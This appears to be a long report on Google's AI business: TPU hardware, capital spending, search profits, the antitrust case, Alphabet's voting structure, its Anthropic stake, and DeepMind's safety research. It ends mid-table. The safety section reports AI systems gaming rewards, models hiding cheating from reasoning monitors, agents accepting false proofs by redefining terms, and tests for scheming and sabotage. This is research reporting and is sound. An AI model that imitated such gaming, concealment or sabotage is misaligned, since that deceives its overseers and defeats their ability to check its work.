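In 2017, Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google published the TPU's performance in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. On six neural networks typical of Google's products, the TPU was generally 15 to 30 times faster than an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip of the same period, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. Nvidia replied that its newer P40 chip was twice as fast as the TPU. In Google's tests, four of the six networks ran far below the TPU's peak speed because weights could not arrive from memory quickly enough.

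### From one chip to thousands

The first TPU could run a trained network but not train one. Later TPUs do both, and Google links them into groups called pods that work on a single model. The chips need fast connections because they hold different parts of the model and constantly exchange results.

| Generation | Year | Trillion operations a second per chip | Chips in the largest pod |
|---|---|---|---|
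| TPU v2 | 2017 | 45 | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 8,960 |
| Trillium (sixth) | 2024 | 918 | 256 |
| Ironwood (seventh) | 2025 | 2,307 | 9,216 |

These speeds are theoretical peaks for 16-bit numbers. Google was offering Ironwood to cloud customers by February 2026.

In an Ironwood pod, the chips form a block in which each connects directly to six others, two in each of three dimensions. Cables join the opposite faces of the block. In a cube of 4 by 4 by 4 chips, these cables shorten the path between opposite corners from nine links to three, and no two chips are more than six links apart. Google joins the cubes with optical switches that steer light with tiny mirrors. If a chip fails, the switches can replace its cube with a spare, so a training run can continue without waiting for repairs.

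### What Alphabet is spending

Alphabet spent $52.5 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). For 2025, it reported $164.7 billion of cash from operations and $73.3 billion of free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending. Capital spending that year was therefore $91.4 billion.

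In February 2026, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), its finance chief said most of it would pay for AI computing for Google DeepMind and cloud customers. By October, Alphabet had raised the forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion, more than twice the 2025 total. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) puts third-quarter spending at $51.4 billion, or 40% of Alphabet's revenue. Free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, after turning negative for the first time in the previous quarter. The company expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

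### How much the advantage is worth

Owning the whole system has some real benefits for Google. Alphabet said it cut the cost of serving each unit of Gemini's output by 78% during 2025, partly by making fuller use of its equipment. Google can also put Gemini in its search engine and on Android phones without another company's permission. Gemini reaches more people through other companies as well. Apple chose it as the basis for its next generation of models, and the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio offered more than 500 million customers an 18-month free trial of Gemini.

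But cheap chips haven't made Gemini the cheapest good model. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compared models' performance with their cost per task. The models with the best performance for their cost came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and none came from Google. One reason is that Gemini tends to write more. In the September tests, Argon used 62,000 tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra used 27,000. At its standard price, Argon cost $3.98 a task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. It was cheaper than Astra at launch only because Google had halved the price. These are the prices customers pay, so Google may still spend less than its rivals to run its models.

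The delay in mid-2026 is stronger evidence against the idea that hardware decides the race. On the July earnings call, as summarised in *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, Alphabet's management said it gave frontier AI development first priority for TPUs. It also said Gemini 4 was already in training, so the company may have chosen to move on from 3.5 Pro. A chip shortage is an unlikely explanation for the delay, and the engineers' complaint that coding had been neglected fits better. Google still didn't have enough capacity for everyone, and management said it would rent some from other companies, including SpaceX, to serve large cloud customers.

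Rivals can also rent what Google owns. Anthropic, whose model is ahead of Gemini on the main index, is a large customer for TPUs.

Distribution seems to be the more durable advantage. The Gemini app kept gaining users while Google had no competitive large model, and its share of American questions rose sharply in the first half of the year. A smaller company that fell so far behind might have lost its customers and funding before it could recover. Google had time to catch up, mostly because advertisers were still paying for its search engine.

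## Search profits, antitrust, shareholders and the stake in Anthropic

Google's search advertising paid for DeepMind's early losses and now helps pay for Gemini. It is also the business that a good chatbot could damage most. In a 1997 book, the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen called this problem the innovator's dilemma. An established company may have a new technology before anyone else but hold it back because the new product would earn less than the one it replaces. A newcomer with no old product to protect then sells it. Google's refusal to release LaMDA looks like a clear example.

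### What a search earns

When someone searches for "running shoes", Google runs an instant auction among advertisers. Each has bid a maximum price for a click, and Google ranks the ads by combining these bids with its estimate of how useful each ad is and how likely people are to click it. Advertisers pay only when someone clicks. A search for the height of a mountain usually attracts no ads, so Google earns nothing from it.

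Google said in March 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year. Its search revenue in 2024 was about $198 billion, or roughly 4 cents a search.

An AI answer can reduce the profit on a search in two ways. People who already have their answer may not click on anything, and running a language model costs more than returning a list of links. In a hypothetical example, a thousand ordinary searches produce 20 clicks at $2 each and cost $2 to answer. With AI answers, the same searches would produce a quarter fewer clicks and cost ten times as much to answer, the cost ratio that Alphabet's chairman suggested in 2023. The last row applies the 78% fall in serving costs that Alphabet reported for Gemini in 2025.

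| Per 1,000 searches | Ad clicks | Revenue | Cost of answering | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 20 | $40 | $2 | $38 |
| AI answers at 2023 costs | 15 | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| AI answers after the 78% fall | 15 | $30 | $4.40 | $25.60 |

Only the $40 comes from published figures, and the other starting numbers are guesses. With these numbers, cheaper computing recovers more than half of the lost profit. To recover the rest, Google would need 48% more searches, or clicks worth $2.83 instead of $2. Higher click prices are plausible because someone who tells a chatbot about a sore knee, a budget and a marathon in May provides much more information for targeting shoe ads. Google can also show AI answers mainly on searches that never carried ads, where it has no revenue to lose.

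### What happened to search revenue

| Period | Search revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $162 billion | |
| 2023 | $175 billion | 8% |
| 2024 | $198 billion | 13% |
| 2025 | $225 billion | 13% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $63.4 billion | 12% |

The last figure comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). ChatGPT has not shrunk Google's search revenue so far. That revenue grew faster in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, even though Google began putting AI Overviews above its search results in May 2024.

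In May 2025, the Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time the previous month, and he blamed AI. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% that day. Google replied that its total number of searches was still growing, including those from Apple devices.

The prediction could still be right about ad clicks per search, even though revenue grew. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that ad clicks rose 8% and the price per click rose 4% in the third quarter of 2026, which together explain the growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). Pichai said that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but Alphabet doesn't publish the number of searches. If searches grew by more than 8%, each one produced fewer ad clicks, as the theory predicts, and Google made up the difference with more searches and a higher price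 per click.

Other companies may also have suffered some of the damage. Google showed 14% fewer ads on its partners' websites, which depend partly on readers arriving from search results. AI answers that save people a visit would contribute to such a fall, but the 14% figure alone doesn't isolate their effect.

The innovator's dilemma therefore explains Google's caution before ChatGPT better than its results afterwards. Google had more time to adapt than the theory usually predicts for an established company, perhaps because people use its search engine out of habit and because Google pays other companies to make it the default.

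### The search case

Google gave Apple, Mozilla and others a share of its advertising revenue for making its search engine the default. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over these payments in 2020. The payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021. A rival without default placement receives fewer searches, so it learns less about which results people find useful, and its results stay worse.

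Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google says it won its position by offering a better search engine. In an appeal brief quoted by MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, it argues that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it. Quality may well have been one reason, but it doesn't explain why Google needed to pay so much for exclusive deals.

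In November 2024, the government proposed remedies that extended the case to AI. It wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and its holdings in AI companies, including Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It was concerned that Google could use such investments to influence the companies most likely to replace its search engine. Anthropic objected that losing Google as an investor would make it a weaker competitor. In March 2025, the government still wanted Google to sell Chrome but dropped its demand that Google sell the AI holdings, saying that a forced sale might have unintended consequences in a fast-changing market. It asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments.

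AI also changed how Mehta saw the market. No witness at the 2023 trial had described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to Google, but chatbots dominated the remedies hearing two years later. Google's lawyer argued that a market changing so quickly didn't need long-term restrictions. The journalist Adi Robertson, reporting from the closing arguments, thought Mehta doubted that a conventional search engine would ever rival Google.

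In September 2025, Mehta concluded that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than traditional search companies had been in decades. The rise of ChatGPT led him to choose milder remedies, and he refused to order the sale of Chrome or ban payments for default placement. It also led him to extend his restrictions to the Gemini app, so that Google could not use exclusive contracts to dominate chatbots as it had dominated search.

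The final judgment lasts six years. Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts, and its default deals may last only one year at a time. It must also share some search data with qualified competitors. The restrictions took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not yet been required to share any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026). A five-member technical committee had yet to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and which companies qualified. Google has since told the court that the government is demanding more than the order requires, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

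Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding. The government wants to stop Google sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that without such a ban Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports. The court had not set a date when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October.

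The states' argument is stronger now that AI is part of the case. A large AI company may be able to build a chatbot as good as Gemini, but few could outbid Google for a place on every iPhone. Google paid all its partners, including websites that carry its ads, a total of $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a fifth of its advertising revenue, according to figures in 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026).

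### Two people with most of the votes

A court can give Alphabet orders that its outside shareholders can't. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, its Class B shares have ten, and its Class C shares have none. The founders and a few other early insiders own the Class B shares, which normally become Class A shares when sold. Google introduced Class C shares in 2014, which let it pay employees and buy companies without diluting the founders' votes.

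Before the annual meeting of June 2026, there were 835.8 million Class B shares, with about 8.36 billion votes. Class A shares had about 5.82 billion, for a total of 14.18 billion. Page and Brin together controlled 52.7%:

0.527 × 14.18 billion = 7.47 billion votes, against 6.71 billion for everyone else.

Together they can outvote all the other shareholders combined, using shares that make up only about 6% of Alphabet's total. Neither has a majority alone, so they have to agree with each other.

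Shareholders put ten proposals to Alphabet's 2026 meeting, and all failed. Boardroom Alpha, which tracks company boards, lists three on AI, covering the board's oversight of AI, AI-generated misinformation, and oversight of how Alphabet uses data for AI. None of the ten was specifically about military use. Such proposals are usually advisory, so Alphabet's directors could have ignored one that passed.

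A proposal to give every share one vote received 31% of the votes cast, but an estimated 96% of those cast by shareholders unconnected to the company. Under Alphabet's voting structure, a proposal can therefore lose heavily even when nearly every outside shareholder supports it. For the same reason, the three AI proposals could not have won much more than a third of the vote without help from insiders, however popular they were. An earlier version of the equal-vote proposal, published in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, criticized Alphabet for taking the public's money but refusing shareholders an equal voice in its management.

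Alphabet had more freedom to keep its promises to DeepMind than an ordinary listed company would have had, because outside shareholders can't replace its management without the support of Page or Brin. This weakens an excuse that most listed companies can give for abandoning their commitments, that impatient shareholders would replace any management that put safety ahead of profit. The two founders could have backed the 3-3-3 board that DeepMind wanted, and Page was sympathetic to the laboratory. Alphabet's directors still have legal duties to the company, and a falling share price makes it harder to attract staff who are paid in shares.

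### The stake in Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Google became one of its first large investors. The figures for Google's investment up to 2025 come from press reports at the time.

| Date | Google's investment |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | About $300 million, for roughly 10% |
| October 2023 | A commitment of up to $2 billion |
| January 2025 | A further $1 billion |
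| April 2026 | $10 billion, with up to $30 billion more if Anthropic meets targets |
| November 2026 | Shares bought alongside Anthropic's stock market listing, under an agreement for about $10 billion |

The unofficial tracking site anthropic-stock.pages.dev gives the terms for April 2026, including a valuation of $350 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) confirms that the $30 billion depends on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the contracts it published. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Google has had an option since March to buy shares at the listing, and that using it reduces the amount left under the financing agreement. The last two rows of the table therefore overlap.

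Google held about 14% of Anthropic before the listing, and its contract capped the stake, according to court documents reported by Fortune (2026). Anthropic expected Google to hold 13.7% after the listing, assuming a price of $74 a share (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The final price was $83. Anthropic (2026) named Google among seven companies that together bought $26.0 billion of shares at that price, but did not give each company's amount. The listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), so a 13.7% stake would be worth roughly $200 billion. In March 2025, when the government stopped asking Google to sell its stake, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion.

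Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N, which carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

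DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a similar arrangement. Google accepted one at Anthropic because it was buying a minority stake from founders who could raise money elsewhere, whereas it already owned all of DeepMind. Google's objection to independent directors was evidently not absolute, since it has put billions of dollars into Anthropic, whose board it can't control.

### The chip contracts

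Google is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers. When Anthropic filed for its listing in October 2026, it had committed to spend at least $114.5 billion on Google's cloud service by 2033. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum a week later at $121.3 billion, about what Google's cloud business would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computing power, but only as Google delivers it. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Microsoft have minimums of $110.0 billion and $44.9 billion.

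The three suppliers also sell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee. Sales through such marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, describes the result as the same few companies acting as shareholders, suppliers, sales channels and competitors at once.

### Stakes in other rivals

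Google also has money in competitors other than Anthropic. In 2015 it invested about $900 million in Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which then had nothing to do with AI. SpaceX now owns SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, so Google has an indirect stake in Musk's AI laboratory. Reuters reported in 2025 that Alphabet had also invested in Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever was one of the two students who came to Google with Geoffrey Hinton after the 2012 auction, and he later helped found OpenAI.

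These holdings now have a large effect on Alphabet's results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 attributes a gain of $99.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic. In the next quarter, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, and its net income fell 24% even though operating profit rose 30%. Most such gains and losses are changes in estimated value, not cash, and are a poor measure of how well Google's own AI is doing.

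### Why Google funds a competitor

One explanation is that Google is hedging, so that it still makes money if Claude beats Gemini. The investment has done very well, but a 13.7% stake offers limited protection. If Anthropic gained $10 billion in value entirely at Google's expense, Google would recover only $1.37 billion through its shares. The chip contracts improve the hedge, because Google also earns money when Anthropic buys more computing power to compete with it.

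Another is that Google is financing its own customer. If Google pays $10 billion for new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends it on Google's chips, Google reports $10 billion of extra cloud revenue. The cash returns to Google, which has in effect paid to run the chips in exchange for the shares. This can make demand look stronger than it is. Google is clearly financing some of Anthropic's spending, but even the full $40 billion promised in 2026 would cover only a third of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google. Anthropic must find the rest elsewhere, and it raised about $91.6 billion from the public in November.

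The third reading, that the investments concentrate power over AI in a few large companies, is harder to judge. Google can't vote on Anthropic's strategy or choose its directors, and Anthropic spreads its work across several suppliers' chips, so no single supplier could easily shut it down. But Google and Amazon together were due to own about 28% of Anthropic. The relationship is also hard to see in Google's own filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for 2026 and found 18 business ties. Both sides named only four of them, and these did not include Google's investment or its cloud contract.

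The terms of Google's deals with Anthropic can also influence the company without giving Google votes or a board seat. Anthropic says its mission is to develop AI responsibly, which could one day mean slowing down. If it stopped training new models, it would still owe Google for the computing power it had promised to buy, and it might miss the revenue targets attached to the money Google has yet to invest. These terms make caution expensive whether or not Google wants Anthropic to take risks, and Anthropic's independent trustees can't cancel them just by voting.

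## Safety research at DeepMind and Google, 2016 to 2026

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write one of the first practical research plans for AI safety while working at Google Brain. DeepMind was building its own safety team at about the same time. Over the next ten years, the two laboratories, and later Google DeepMind, tried several ways of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and published many disappointing results.

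### The early work

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents in systems that engineers could already build or soon would. They described five problems, using a cleaning robot as their main example:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going around it takes longer.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up.
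- Scalable supervision: the owner can't check every decision about what to throw away.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping, but not on an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that were safe in an office are dangerous in a factory.

DeepMind turned several such problems into very simple video games in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent learned from a visible score, while a hidden score measured what the researchers wanted. In one game, the agent earned reward for every tomato that looked watered. Instead of watering them, it could put a bucket over its head, which made every tomato look watered. Two standard reinforcement learning programs did well on the visible scores but failed the games where the hidden score measured something different. The researchers had expected this, because the programs could not learn about the hidden score. The games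 therefore defined the problems clearly but gave little evidence about how often real systems would have them.

Both projects are now mostly of historical interest. A third early idea, reward modelling, is still in use. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. They trained a network, the reward model, to predict the answers:

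P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If the model gives clip A a score of 1 and clip B a score of 2, it predicts a 27% chance that a person will prefer A. If the person chooses A, training raises A's score and lowers B's. The scores then serve as rewards for a second system. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip without a coded definition of one, using about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

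People can be fooled, though. In the same research, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the hand appeared to be holding it. In 2018, Jan Leike, Shane Legg and colleagues at DeepMind proposed training AI assistants to help people judge work they could not judge alone, then using those assistants to help train stronger ones.

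### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

DeepMind's researchers call it specification gaming when a system earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted. In a 2017 DeepMind experiment, a simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the brick upside down instead of stacking it.

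Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an example in 2022. An agent gained reward for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order and lost reward for breaking that order. During training it had a partner that always visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that used the wrong order, the agent still moved skilfully, but it followed the new partner and collected one penalty after another.

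The two failures need different remedies. A careful engineer could have found the Lego mistake by rereading the reward formula. The formula for the spheres was correct, but "visit the spheres in order" and "follow your partner" had earned the same reward throughout training. Training with some unreliable partners would have made the two behaviors earn different rewards.

Engineers can do this only for the alternatives they think of. A language model that has learned to be honest may behave the same as one that has learned to please whoever is checking, and the two may differ only when nobody is checking.

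### Supervising a stronger system

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a method of supervision. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides which one wins. The three researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Irving later moved to DeepMind.

Suppose one system gives a false total for a list of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one number. The system must state a total for each half of the list. If these two totals add up to the false total, at least one of them is also false, and the opponent points to it. The system must then split that half the same way. After ten splits, one number is left for the judge to look up.

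In the OpenAI team's first experiment, the judge was a network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing them.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate by having strong language models argue before weaker ones, which acted as judges, about reading comprehension, mathematics, programming and other subjects. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Debate produced more accurate judgments on every kind of task, but consultancy of this sort is a weak baseline. Compared with a judge who answers alone, which is a more useful baseline, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and had mixed results otherwise.

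The judges in that study were also AI models, and the researchers did not train the debaters to win. Such training could make them more truthful or just more persuasive. A dishonest debater might build an argument so long that its opponent can identify the argument as wrong but can't find the faulty step.

*MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, deals with cheating that takes several steps. A system can learn to take early steps that let it cheat later, just as DeepMind's Atari program learned to value moves that raised its score later.

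Take a model that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and earns 1 point if the program passes. Suppose its programs pass thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. The expected rewards for the first step are

thorough tests: 0.6

trivial tests: 1.0.

Ordinary training therefore teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA stops the final point from affecting the first step. Instead, an overseer reads the tests and scores them on how useful they look for the rest of the job. If the overseer gives the thorough tests 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.1, the model learns to write thorough tests. The model still earns its point for the second step by writing a program that passes the tests.

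A step that only makes sense as preparation for cheating earns nothing extra, so the overseer doesn't have to detect the whole scheme. In one experiment, an agent had to push a single box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera and push in more boxes for extra reward, while the MONA agent did the task as intended.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing tests that only look thorough. It can also make a system less capable, because the system can't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its early steps. A company competing on long, difficult tasks may find that loss of capability hard to accept.

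### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to examine the model's internal calculations. The numbers each layer outputs, called activations, are hard to interpret because a model seems to store many more concepts than it has units, so each unit responds to several unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate the concepts. Like Google Brain's cat network, it learns by rebuilding its input. But it turns the activations into a much longer list of features, and a penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero.

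Suppose a layer has only two units and the autoencoder has three features. "Dog" is (1, 0), "French" is (0, 1) and "legal text" is (0.6, 0.8). The layer produces (1.2, 1.6). Two combinations rebuild this exactly:

1.2 × dog + 1.6 × French = (1.2, 1.6)

2 × legal text = (1.2, 1.6).

The second incurs a smaller penalty because it uses one feature instead of two. The autoencoder therefore selects the legal text feature, which is the more plausible interpretation if most passages involve only a few of the concepts a model represents. Training does not name the features, so researchers infer what each one means from the passages that activate it.

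In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. They contained over 30 million features, and training them took about 15% of the compute used to train the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The release gave outside researchers autoencoders that few universities could have paid to train.

Eight months later, the team published a negative result. Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues had compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe for detecting harmful requests from a model's activations, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples.

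| Method | Familiar kinds of request | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Poor | Poor |
| About 20 features | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

The autoencoders were supposed to find the model's real concepts, so they should have had an advantage on unfamiliar requests. The team gave basic research on them a lower priority. The features may still be useful, because autoencoders can suggest things nobody expected, while a probe finds only what someone has already thought to look for. Google DeepMind released a larger Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. By then, Nanda's team had largely given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and had described a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers choose a safety problem and test whether looking inside the model works better than simpler methods.

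### The 2025 plan

Google DeepMind brought much of this work together in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The plan divides severe risks into four groups:

| Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Misuse | A person uses the AI to cause harm |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does something its developers did not intend |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it |
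| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and AI systems interact badly, though no single one is at fault |

The paper focuses on misuse and misalignment. The researchers thought that ordinary safety engineering could handle many mistakes, and that structural risks needed new rules and institutions more than technical fixes.

The plan calls for developers to prevent misuse by testing models for dangerous abilities under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, then restricting and monitoring access. It has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model with the right aims, using methods such as debate to supervise it. The second, in case that fails, is to use monitoring and limited permissions to stop a misaligned model from doing serious damage.

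The plan assumes that AI will continue to develop through roughly the current methods, that its abilities won't stop at the human level, and that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It also assumes that AI may speed up its own development, but without sudden large jumps in ability. This last assumption matters most, because developers can learn from the failures of weaker models only if the next models are not too different. After a sudden jump, both lines of defence could depend on tests designed for a much less capable system.

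Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told the news site TechCrunch that AGI was too poorly defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. This is a fair criticism of any forecast about AGI, but monitoring a model for sabotage doesn't require a definition of AGI. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told the site he doubted that AI could realistically improve itself. That objection looks weaker now, though Google has not reported the rapid self-improvement that some people expected. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, but that the process as a whole had not accelerated significantly.

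In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) raise the problem, for any plan of this kind, that an AI that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that better methods could avoid the trade-off. The remedies they suggest include good governance and controls like those Google DeepMind proposes.

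Access controls work best against outsiders. They offer much less protection if the person misusing the system runs the company or has a legitimate contract to use it, and research on the model can't solve that.

### Reading the model's reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, supervisors can monitor that reasoning as well as its answer. A model that is about to cheat on a programming task often writes down its plan first. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning, models needed considerable help to hide their plans from a monitor.

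If developers penalise a model for writing such plans, it may stop writing them but keep cheating. Google accidentally penalised a model in this way during one training run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts had also been applied to the model's written reasoning.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

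If the model had cheated on 100 tasks at the start and cheating rose in line with those signs, it would cheat on 126 by the end, and unmentioned cases would rise from 11 to 46. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought cheating was declining. In a comparable run without the penalty, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This is only one pair of runs, but it is good evidence that developers can damage their monitoring without meaning to. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

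Even without such a penalty, some models may be able to hide their plans. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its written reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not exist yet.

### Tests for cheating and sabotage

Google DeepMind also studied what happens when many AI agents work together. It gave 71 difficult mathematics problems to 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and told the agents to cooperate and follow the rules. They correctly solved 37 problems in less than an hour. One agent then discovered that it could get false proofs accepted by redefining the terms in a problem. If "prime number" can mean any number, for example, it is easy to prove that every number is prime. The most detailed account of the experiment is Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs*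 (2026), a machine-written French summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

The trick spread, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, often with a single line of code. Some agents noticed the cheating, warned the others, and reported it to the human supervisors through a tool meant for software bugs.

According to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026), about 14% of the 100 agents cheated and a quarter reported the cheating, so at least 60 did neither. The reports are encouraging because nobody had set up a channel for them. But the small minority that cheated still filled the results with false proofs, and the agents that objected did not stop them. All the agents used the same model, so tests of a single copy may be a poor guide to how a group will behave. That June, Google DeepMind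 and its partners had announced $10 million for research on the safety of such groups.

Other tests look for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming. This kind of argument will not hold once models become capable enough, so researchers also need to find out whether a more capable model would scheme.

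*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an attempt to test for scheming using real programming tasks from Google's internal safety research. The tasks gave the model a chance to tamper with safeguards, such as the monitor that reads its reasoning, but no reason to do so. The researchers did not plant any weaknesses in the code, because models are getting better at recognising artificial tests.

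In another set of tests, Gemini committed less sabotage after an AI investigator removed phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the instructions, according to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. The reader adds that models behaved sometimes better and sometimes worse when they suspected a test. This makes it hard to know how far the sabotage rates apply outside the tests. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such sabotage, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

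### How much of this reaches released models

Reward modelling has had the most influence. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0 describes training the model on people's preferences, and other developers use similar methods. These methods have helped make chatbots safer, but also more useful and easier to sell, so Google also had commercial reasons to adopt them.

In January 2026 János Kramár, Nanda and colleagues reported that Google had added probes to the public versions of Gemini to detect attempts at misuse. These probes were developed from the simple method that had outperformed the sparse autoencoders. Long inputs were the main difficulty. If a probe averages its scores over 100,000 tokens, a harmful request of 50 tokens can raise the average by only 0.0005. The researchers designed new probes that could still detect a short harmful passage in a long input. Probes also need little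 extra computation, because the model has already calculated the activations they use.

There is no comparable public evidence that Google trains Gemini with debate or MONA. Both would require changing how a model is trained, which might slow its development or make it less capable. Google has found it easier to adopt safety methods that improve the product or can be added to a finished model.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) was an outside test of programming agents released by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, and some misaligned behaviour by all three. A year later, Google's models compared much less well with other companies' models on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an American AI security company, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

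| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
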